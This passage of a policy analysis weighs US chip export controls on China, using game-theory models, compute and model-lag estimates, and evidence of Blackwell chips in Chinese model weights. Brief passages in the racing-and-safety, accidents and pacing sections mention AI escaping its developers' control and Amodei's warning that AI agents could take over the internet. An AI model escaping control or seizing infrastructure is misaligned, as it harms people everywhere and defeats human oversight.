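U is how good the deal is for a state, V is what that state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. Suppose a chip sale is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China. Then U = 2 − k(5 − 2) = 2 − 3k. If k is 0, the United States cares only about its own gain, and U is 2. If k is one-half, U is 0.5. If k is two-thirds, U is 0, and if k is any higher, the United States should refuse the sale even though it would gain from it.

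As k grows, the gap outweighs everything else. Each country's lead is the other's deficit, so if both cared only about the gap, the contest would be zero-sum even though every trade made both richer. Scott's position amounts to a very high k.

Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher when the partner is an old adversary, when the matter concerns security, when the state's own power is declining, and when the partner can easily turn its gains into influence elsewhere. Americans cite all four as reasons to worry about selling chips to China. The Netherlands has less reason to compare its gains with China's, so the Dutch government can favor a scanner sale that the US government opposes.

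By the same formula, the deal is worth 5 + 3k to China, which is positive however much China cares about the gap. Yet Beijing kept most of the approved H200s out. Graylin takes this as proof that China is not racing to AGI, since a country in a hurry would have taken chips he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's. He says Beijing preferred to give its own chip makers customers. But a government that cares a great deal about relative position might make the same choice, giving up some AI progress now to avoid depending on its rival. Either way, Chinese leaders evidently did not value the deal at 5.

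W should also include only what the sale adds. If China could get four-fifths of the same benefit from Huawei or smugglers, the American sale gives it 1 instead of 5, and the sale is worthwhile at any value of k. People who agree on the theory can therefore disagree about the sale if they disagree about how well China would do without it.

### When the gap matters less

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when only two states matter. Suppose the United States compares itself equally with five other powers. It sells chips to one of them, gaining 2 while the buyer gains 5 and the other four gain nothing. The five gain 1 on average, so the United States has moved ahead of their average. With many rivals, a state that refuses to trade falls behind those that trade.

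This reply works well for ordinary trade but less well for the most advanced AI, where American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else. That situation is close to the two-state case that Snidal conceded.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why a state should mind if another gains more. In his model, states want only their own absolute gains, but after they have had a chance to cooperate, one may attack the other. If the expected losses from war are small enough that the side that gained more would use its gain to attack, the other side refuses to cooperate. If the expected losses would deter even the stronger side, the gap does no harm and both cooperate.

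In Powell's account, k depends on what the rival could do with its gains. Nuclear weapons make a major war between the United States and China ruinous for both, which should keep k low. Graylin argues similarly that the two countries have had weapons pointed at each other for decades and that neither would shut down the other's power grid just because a new model made it possible. According to the theory of decisive advantage, AI could change this by letting one side attack without fear of retaliation, but nobody has shown that it could. Hacking, however, is already cheap, and states do it constantly without starting a war, so nuclear weapons do not deter everything a rival could do with AI.

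### Racing and safety

Even a race with one winner need not be zero-sum, because both racers can lose. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how this can happen by modeling teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to build in, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is the hostility between the teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

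Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). If it cuts its own safety to just below s − d, it wins, with an expected payoff of nearly s − d. The follower lets the leader win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which means s is at most d/e. A more careful leader gets overtaken, so the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster, where a lead of 1 is the most a team could gain by abandoning all precautions.

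| Leader's advantage (d) | Chance of disaster if hostility is 1 | Chance of disaster if hostility is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The percentages come from the model's simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. But the pattern supports Amodei's argument that a clear lead buys time for safety work, and shows why a near-tie is dangerous for everyone. Triolo points out in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could produce a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. Amodei could reconcile that warning with his later position by arguing that a race is most dangerous when it is close, and that denying China chips keeps it from being close.

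His critics can also use the model, because safety in it depends on the lead divided by the hostility. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and hostility 0.5, which gives a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Chip controls widen the lead to 0.45, but China sees them as an attempt to hold it down and hostility rises to 0.9. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. One state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. Nobody has measured how much chip controls add to hostility between the United States and China, which have many other reasons to distrust each other.

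In the model, safety depends on a lab's lead over its nearest competitor, which for a leading American lab is usually another American lab. Widening the gap with China therefore does little for safety without the domestic law that Amodei's plan also needs.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to sacrifice to get ahead. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and an agreement to slow down is hard to check without information about the other teams' capabilities.

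### Accidents that would harm both sides

AI could be a race that one country wins, a market in which both gain, or a hazard that both share. The racing model leads to the third view because it gives every team the same payoff in a disaster. An AI system that escaped its developers' control in California would also be a danger in Shanghai, and vice versa.

Graylin thinks people might lose control of AI, but he worries more about hackers and terrorists, whom the threat of retaliation does not deter. He proposes a hotline between the two governments, so that neither mistakes a criminal attack for an act of war. He also wants them to tell each other about weaknesses found in banks and power grids, and to program the machines that synthesise proteins and viruses to refuse dangerous sequences. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of these machines. Chip controls would not prevent this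 kind of misuse, since some of the relevant models are tiny. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million parameters and runs on his laptop.

Sharing weaknesses is the hardest of these to agree on, because each government's spies would like to use the weaknesses it would have to report. The machine controls look more practical, because neither government gains when a terrorist makes a virus.

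Triolo warns that the race itself is dangerous. If Washington and Beijing both believe that the first to reach AGI will dominate the other for good, neither can let the other get there first. As one gets close, the other may attack its data centres, and Beijing may move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best American chips. Even a mistaken belief that the other side was nearly there could be enough to provoke an attack. The danger is a reason for the leading country to be careful about announcing a race for permanent dominance, though not necessarily a reason for it to sell chips.

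### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar calls the same weekend. Amodei warned that unless researchers slowed down, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet within six to twelve months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), he wrote that pacing the technology worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In the same essay he said a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and the United States should keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment.

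The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how Beijing would view cooperation on safety while the United States was restricting China's compute. She also said each country wants to keep the other from gaining a chokepoint over it.

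After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent later said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

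In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said no major military operation should start without a person involved, and that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Nothing the governments have announced would limit the size of a training run or slow anyone's AI development.

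### Whether chip controls help or hinder a deal

In 2025 Triolo said that the controls had so far prevented any real collaboration on AI safety. Events in 2026 count against the strong form of that claim. The alert channel came while the controls were in force, and the agreement on military AI came three days after Washington tightened them. But these agreements required only small concessions, and an agreement to slow down would require much larger ones.

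A simple game shows how controls could affect such an agreement. Suppose each country can pace its AI development or race. Each gets 10 if both pace and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both countries do best by cooperating, but a country that does not trust the other is safer racing. With these payoffs, each should pace if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pace. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, who call the "AI race" a misnomer in Fortune (2026), object to describing AI as zero-sum, and a stag hunt is one alternative.

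Chip controls change the payoffs in three ways. First, a United States with a large lead loses less if it paces and China cheats. If this raised its payoff in that case from 0 to 3, it should pace when it thinks the chance of China pacing is above one-fifth. Second, China, already behind, would lose more by pacing while the United States raced. If its payoff fell from 0 to −4, it would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the United States would pace. Third, China would gain less by racing without enough chips. If its payoffs for racing also fell from 6 and 4 to 4 and 1, it would need to be only about 45 per cent sure. Controls therefore make the United States more willing to agree, but their effect on China depends on whether its fear of falling further behind outweighs the smaller gains from racing.

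China also has reason to hesitate because the United States would stay ahead if both countries slowed by the same amount. China would probably want something in return for accepting second place, and chips are the obvious thing to ask for. Amodei's proposal offers none, and a permanent Blackwell ban would rule out offering the best ones.

Checking an agreement would also involve chips, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them and is therefore much easier to detect than writing software. Inspectors would need to know how many China had. Open purchases from Nvidia leave records but smuggling does not, and Beijing would have to disclose Huawei's output. On the other hand, if China depended on scarce imports, it would have fewer chips to count. The effort to track American exports has also begun to produce the tools that inspectors would use. Both countries therefore have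 a reason to keep records now, even if an agreement is years away.

### Where one side's gain is the other's loss

Weapons are the clearest case of rivalry, because a drone that finds its target more reliably helps the side that launches it and harms the side it attacks. Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer who argued for chip controls in the Open to Debate event, said that in Ukraine a $20,000 drone can destroy a $60,000 radar. Even with weapons, the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a war that a machine starts by mistake, which is why Trump and Xi could agree on human involvement.

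Hacking is partly a contest, because a model like Mythos is most useful to whoever has it first. But criminals in a third country threaten both American and Chinese banks, and a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

Market share falls in between. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, argued beside Hurd that early leads last, pointing out that Google went from 16 per cent of internet searches in 2002 to about 90 per cent by the end of the decade. Market shares are zero-sum because they always add up to 100 per cent, but total sales can grow, so a company with 80 per cent of a $100 billion market sells less than one with half of a $300 billion market. Google's dominance hurt other search companies, but people everywhere got better search.

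Medicine is mostly not a contest. A cancer cure discovered in China would work for American patients too, and the knowledge does not run out as more people use it. Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote in *Foreign Policy* that climate change, disaster response and pandemic prevention would benefit from joint American and Chinese investment. In medicine, Gorman worries about control of supply. She imagines a person losing access to a personalised medicine after criticising the Chinese government. That could happen if one country ran the service, but a government cannot withdraw a published method or a model that people have already downloaded.

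Export policy is difficult because the same chips do all of these things, and Washington cannot sell China an H200 that does only medical work. Grieco's formula gives a rough way to weigh the mixture. Take the earlier sale, worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China, and suppose that the United States barely minds a gap in civilian uses (k = 0.1) but strongly minds a gap in military ones (k = 3). If 10 per cent of the difference in gains is military, the average k is 0.39, which is below two-thirds, so the sale is worth making. If 25 per cent is military, the average is about 0.83, and the sale is not worth making. The cutoff is a military share of about a fifth.

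Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies developing China's most advanced models were all civilian and had little or no connection to its military. But a civilian company can still sell to a military, as Anthropic says DeepSeek does. Neither claim establishes what share of the benefit is military.

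## Whether withholding chips slows a rival's AI

A chip sale helps China only by what it adds to the compute China already has. Researchers have estimated how much that is and how far Chinese models trail American ones. It is harder to tell how much of this lag comes from a shortage of chips, because Chinese labs seem to have trained many of their best models on American chips.

### How much compute each country has

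Epoch AI, a research institute, uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, as of October 2026, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, repeats Epoch's yearly figures for the American share of new compute. That share was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

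Researchers add up different chips by converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak performance by an H100's, so an H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.3. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, and Epoch thinks it makes Huawei's chips look better than they are, because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, about a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, not counting chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

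ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.7 million H100e by adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity. A colleague then estimated that China's chatbots, business software and training runs need 2.8 million. The second estimate assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, within a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. The same method gives 1.9 million at 30 per cent and 5.6 million at 10 per cent, so the close match between the two estimates may be partly luck.

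Rented chips are the fastest-changing part of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access could supply a quarter of that compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). At one third, Chinese firms would have 50% more compute than the chips inside the country provide. The estimate predates BIS's November rule, which would cut this supply if BIS can enforce it.

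### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American score. It finds that since 2023 every leading model on the index has been American and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

In May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch had put the lag at three months in October 2025. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this is not a comparison of countries, since some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed.

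Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports a much smaller gap of 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Many votes are on everyday questions that both models answer well.

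The gap looks wider in hacking. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the American and British governments jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and found its cyber abilities significantly below those of the newest American models. One possible reason is that American companies restrict access to their best models for hacking, so Chinese labs cannot query those models to distil them.

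### What the difference in compute predicts

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimated that an American advantage of about 16-fold in training compute would imply a 13-month lead, and that distillation erases roughly half of it. This leaves about 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average of seven. But the institute used Epoch's index to make the estimate, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

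The growth rates that put a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute about 11 months behind give almost the same answer, since they put a lab with a sixteenth about 13 months behind. By this reasoning, each halving of China's compute sets its labs back a little over three months, or about a month and a half if distillation recovers half of the loss.

Cutting off a quarter of China's compute would then set its labs back only about 1.3 months, or less with distillation. Doubling a lab's compute does not make its models twice as good, so even a large change in chip supply changes the lag only modestly. But the number of copies of a model that a country can run is proportional to its chips, so withholding chips does more against a threat like Patel's automated hackers than the lag in months suggests.

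### American chips behind Chinese models

The small gap between the models, which critics of the controls often cite as proof that withholding chips does not work, would be good evidence if Chinese labs had been using only Chinese chips. According to a May 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly through remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of these chips in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded.

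The small gap could therefore mean either that chips matter less than US officials thought or that Chinese labs got enough of them anyway. Similarly, if patients in a drug trial's control group buy the drug elsewhere and recover as well as the treated group, the trial has not shown that the drug is useless.

Differences in funding also make the effect of the controls harder to isolate. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese labs lack compute because of both the controls and limited capital. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of the leading Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined,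 according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies would probably still have much less compute if the controls ended tomorrow. But the controls may also account for some of the spending gap, because they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

### Reading the chips from a model's weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small research group called Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence of which chips Chinese labs had used. He examined models whose weights the labs had released.

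Before training starts, a computer fills the model with random-looking numbers. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The chip's processing units share the work, so the number of units determines where each value lands. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 units, one unit fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the same values go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

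Training overwrites most of these numbers, but those belonging to words or symbols that never appeared in the training text can survive unchanged in the published file. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. A match reveals the chip generation because Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, its B200 and B300 have 148, and its GB200 and GB300 have 152.

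Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. DePue then repeated the process on real hardware. A B300, which is a Blackwell chip, exactly reproduced 445 of 469 surviving rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but an H100, which is a Hopper chip, failed to reproduce them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 succeeded and the B300 failed. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models he tested whose developers had named it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

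This is strong evidence that the labs used Blackwells at the start of training. A lab could have generated the first numbers on one machine and trained the model on another, but it would have had little reason to. The pattern "supports, without proving" the conclusion that the labs also trained the models on Blackwells, according to the study as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The weights do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese lab could lawfully rent Blackwells in Malaysia when these models came out.

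AMD's MI300X can produce the same layout with half or more of its units switched off. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. Even if he is wrong about them, the MI300X is also an American chip that needs a licence for China, so the labs would still have depended on American hardware.

DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified his results, but he does not name them, and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Soha also reports that the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper. A Hopper match does not show whether those companies bought their chips lawfully, because the H100, the H200 and the weakened H800 that Nvidia once sold to China all leave the same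 pattern.

DePue also estimated how many chips the labs needed, though he has little confidence in the numbers. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives his figures as 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. Those 12,000 chips equal 27,000 to 41,000 H100e, depending on the Blackwell model, or at most 1.5 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country.

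If so few chips are enough, only nearly airtight controls can stop a determined lab from completing a strong model. But beyond the final training run, labs also need chips for the many experiments that help them decide what to train, and for serving the finished model to users. The study suggests that the labs' total spending on controlled chips is probably in the billions of dollars, compared with more than $500 million for the chips in those five runs.

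### What Chinese developers say about shortage

Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, told investors on 18 November 2026 that the remote access rule BIS had announced a few days earlier "sets everyone back in China". He said everyone would have less advanced compute and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. In October Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, which dropped the deal in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*.

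Running finished models was less of a problem. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company's more efficient models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. He said the rule would therefore not substantially reduce cloud revenue. Lau expected the rule to speed up China's own chip industry in the long run.

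Lau had been more relaxed about the controls in November 2023, after Washington widened its first ban. He said then that Tencent had enough Nvidia chips for "at least a couple more generations" of its main model, BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023) reports. He still expected the ban to hurt Tencent's chip rental business, and in 2025 the company said shortages were limiting its cloud growth. A stockpile can hide the effect of a ban for several years, so the small gap between models in 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls tightened.

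Company statements are not neutral evidence, because executives want to reassure shareholders and may also want to persuade Washington that the controls will only help Huawei. Lau's admission that training would slow served neither aim, so it is more believable than his prediction about Chinese chips.

Some Chinese companies say they can already manage without American chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It thinks they could train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

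### What the approved H200s would add

The licences BIS granted for sales to China up to May 2026 allow an estimate of what a more open policy would do. They cover 879,000 chips, which equal 879,000 H100e if all are counted as H200s. Counting the AMD chips separately would raise the total a little.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Most have about half the performance of an H100, so together they come to about 880,000 H100 equivalents. The approved American chips would therefore have matched Huawei's output for the year.

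| Compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that BIS approved for China | 879,000 |
| Chips that companies applied to sell to China, if all were H200s | 3.4 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| The part of Huawei's output that needs no foreign memory | about 500,000 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

Huawei's production depends heavily on foreign parts. Epoch estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and another 80,000 will need smuggled memory. Without that memory, the approved chips would equal about 21 months of Huawei's production.

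David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H100e. At that rate, the approved sales would equal one and a half to four years of Huawei's output. None of these figures includes China's other chip makers. If those companies together made half as much as Epoch estimates for Huawei, the approved sales would still equal two-thirds of a year's Chinese production.

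Since China already has 2 to 2.7 million H100e, the approved chips would have increased its stock by a third or more. If each doubling of China's compute shortens the American lead by a little over three months, the approved chips would have shortened it by about one and a half months, and selling all 3.4 million would have shortened it by four or five. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

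These sales look much smaller beside American supply. Nvidia's output this year is about 13 times Huawei's output and the approved H200s combined. That may reassure someone who cares most about the overall balance, but it will not reassure anyone worried about a particular Chinese lab getting enough chips for a dangerous model.

The actual increase has been far smaller because Beijing kept most of the H200s out. If all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the quarter to October had been H200s at $25,000 each, that would have been about 96,000 chips, or about 11 per cent of Huawei's yearly output.

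### Why the date of powerful AI changes the verdict

Amodei's case for hurrying assumes that the decisive advances in AI will come soon. An H200 sold in 2026 will help a Chinese lab for perhaps five years, so it could matter a great deal if those advances come in 2028, but it will be obsolete by 2040.

The harm from refusing a sale may come later. In an invented example, refusing to sell H200s keeps China an extra 1.5 months behind until 2031. It also pushes China to develop its chip industry faster, so that it can meet its own needs in 2034 instead of 2036, which shortens the American lead by six months during those two years. Refusal would then help the United States if decisive AI arrives before 2031, hurt it if decisive AI arrives between 2034 and 2036, and make little difference at any other time.

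People can agree on every measurement of chips and models and still disagree about whether to sell, because they may assign different probabilities to the early and later dates. Someone who gives the early date a 40 per cent chance and the later one a 10 per cent chance should be indifferent, since refusing to sell has an expected gain of 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 months, and an expected loss of 0.1 × 6, also 0.6 months. With chances of 60 and 5 per cent, refusing is better by 0.6 months. With chances of 10 and 15 per cent, selling is better by 0.75 months.

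The real dates and sizes are uncertain, and withholding chips may not speed up China's industry at all. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by the power its chips use, will rise only from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. If these forecasts are right, withholding chips will keep most of its effect for the rest of the decade, and the argument for selling depends on later advances.

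### What results would count against each side

The clearest test may come in 2027, when, according to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. If V5 arrives on time and is only four to seven months behind the best American models, the claim that China needs American chips to keep up will look much weaker. If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, DePue's method could help check whether it used Nvidia chips after all. Researchers would also need to know how much DeepSeek trained V5 on the outputs of American models, since this practice, called distillation, can partly make up for weak chips.

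A delayed or disappointing V5 would be evidence against the claim that China will do just as well without Nvidia. So would a noticeable delay in Tencent's next model, as Lau predicted, or a lag on Epoch's index that grew to at least a year once Chinese labs lost access to rented chips.

A smaller change in the lag would be weak evidence. If the November rule removed a quarter of China's compute, the lag would be expected to grow by about 1.3 months, before accounting for distillation, and it has already varied between four and 14 months since 2023. The American share of new compute has risen by more than 15 percentage points since 2024, while the lag of open models has grown by only about a month. This is mild evidence against denying China chips, but smuggled and rented chips, distillation and old stockpiles could each have hidden part of the effect. Epoch or someone else would have to keep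 counting the chips Chinese labs actually use, because a steady lag would count against denial only if those labs had lost access to American compute.

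## Whether lost sales weaken the seller and build up the rival's industry

Even if a ban on selling chips to China slows Chinese AI, chip companies say it hurts the United States, because Nvidia loses money it would have spent developing better chips and Huawei gains the customers. Both effects depend on how many chips the two companies can make. Nvidia loses little by refusing a Chinese buyer while other customers are waiting, and Huawei gains little if it has no spare chips to sell.

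### Nvidia's losses so far

Nvidia took its clearest loss in the spring of 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the rules for China, so few other customers wanted the stock. It wrote off $4.5 billion and missed out on about $2.5 billion of sales that quarter, according to Particle's *Nvidia Drops China From Forecasts As US Tightens AI Chip Controls*. The missed sales were about 6 per cent of its revenue. Nvidia expected to lose another $8 billion in the next quarter, according to a Reuters report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

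Caixin Global (2025) reports that by October 2025 Huang was saying Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. That figure overstates the lost revenue because it covers only Nvidia's open sales to China. Chinese labs were also using smuggled and rented chips, and the first buyers had usually paid Nvidia for those. According to a JPMorgan report covered in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the controls began. Multinational companies often pay their bills there, so this does not show how many chips served Chinese users, but Nvidia probably recovered some of the lost sales through Singapore.

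Nvidia's licensed H200 business was small. In the quarter to July 2026 it brought in less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue, and in the first half of the financial year Nvidia recorded a $0.4 billion charge on excess H200 stock and orders, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). In the following quarter, its licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the current quarter and, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), says this assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China.

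The November rule on remote access could cost far more, because it affects data centres in other countries that buy Nvidia's newest chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for chips like Vera Rubin. The German investor article *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* reports that Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, thinks export controls put up to 10 per cent of revenue at risk.

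| Sales lost or at risk | Amount | Compared with Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales lost in the quarter to April 2025 | $2.5 billion | 6% of that quarter's revenue |
| Licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, since stopped | $2.4 billion | 2% of that quarter's revenue |
| Huang's 2025 estimate of China's AI market | $50 billion | 11% of revenue at the current yearly rate |
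| Jefferies' forecast for the November rule | $44–62 billion next year | 10–14% of data-centre revenue at the current yearly rate |

Jefferies and Kress could both be right. Jefferies estimated what the affected customers would have bought, while Kress was describing revenue after other customers had taken their place. Her claim is plausible for now. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter, and Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and factory capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

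Those commitments also increase Nvidia's risk if the shortage ends. It has promised to spend $203 billion of the total in its next financial year and will owe the money even if orders fall. It would then lack orders from the customers it had turned away. UA.News' *Nvidia припиняє продажі передових ШІ-чипів у Китаї* warns that in the long run Nvidia could lose potential buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

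Nvidia may have more to fear from competition outside China that has little to do with export controls. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest estimates that Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 per cent, from over 80 per cent in 2023–2025, as those developers turn to other suppliers and their own chips.

### Whether less revenue means less research

In May 2025 Huang warned that losing access to China would be a "tremendous loss" (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang warns of a ‘tremendous loss’*). The argument that this would hold back American technology depends on Nvidia spending less on research if it earned less in China. At Nvidia's average profit margin, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales would have left about $1.8 billion after the cost of making the chips. In the same quarter Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks, three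 times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include all its research. It could have made up for the lost profit by paying shareholders about 6 per cent less.

Smaller companies are less able to withstand lost sales. AMD's MI308 chip needed a licence from the same month as the H20, and the company expected to lose $1.5 billion of sales in 2025. That was also about 6 per cent of a year's revenue, but AMD had much lower profits to absorb the loss.

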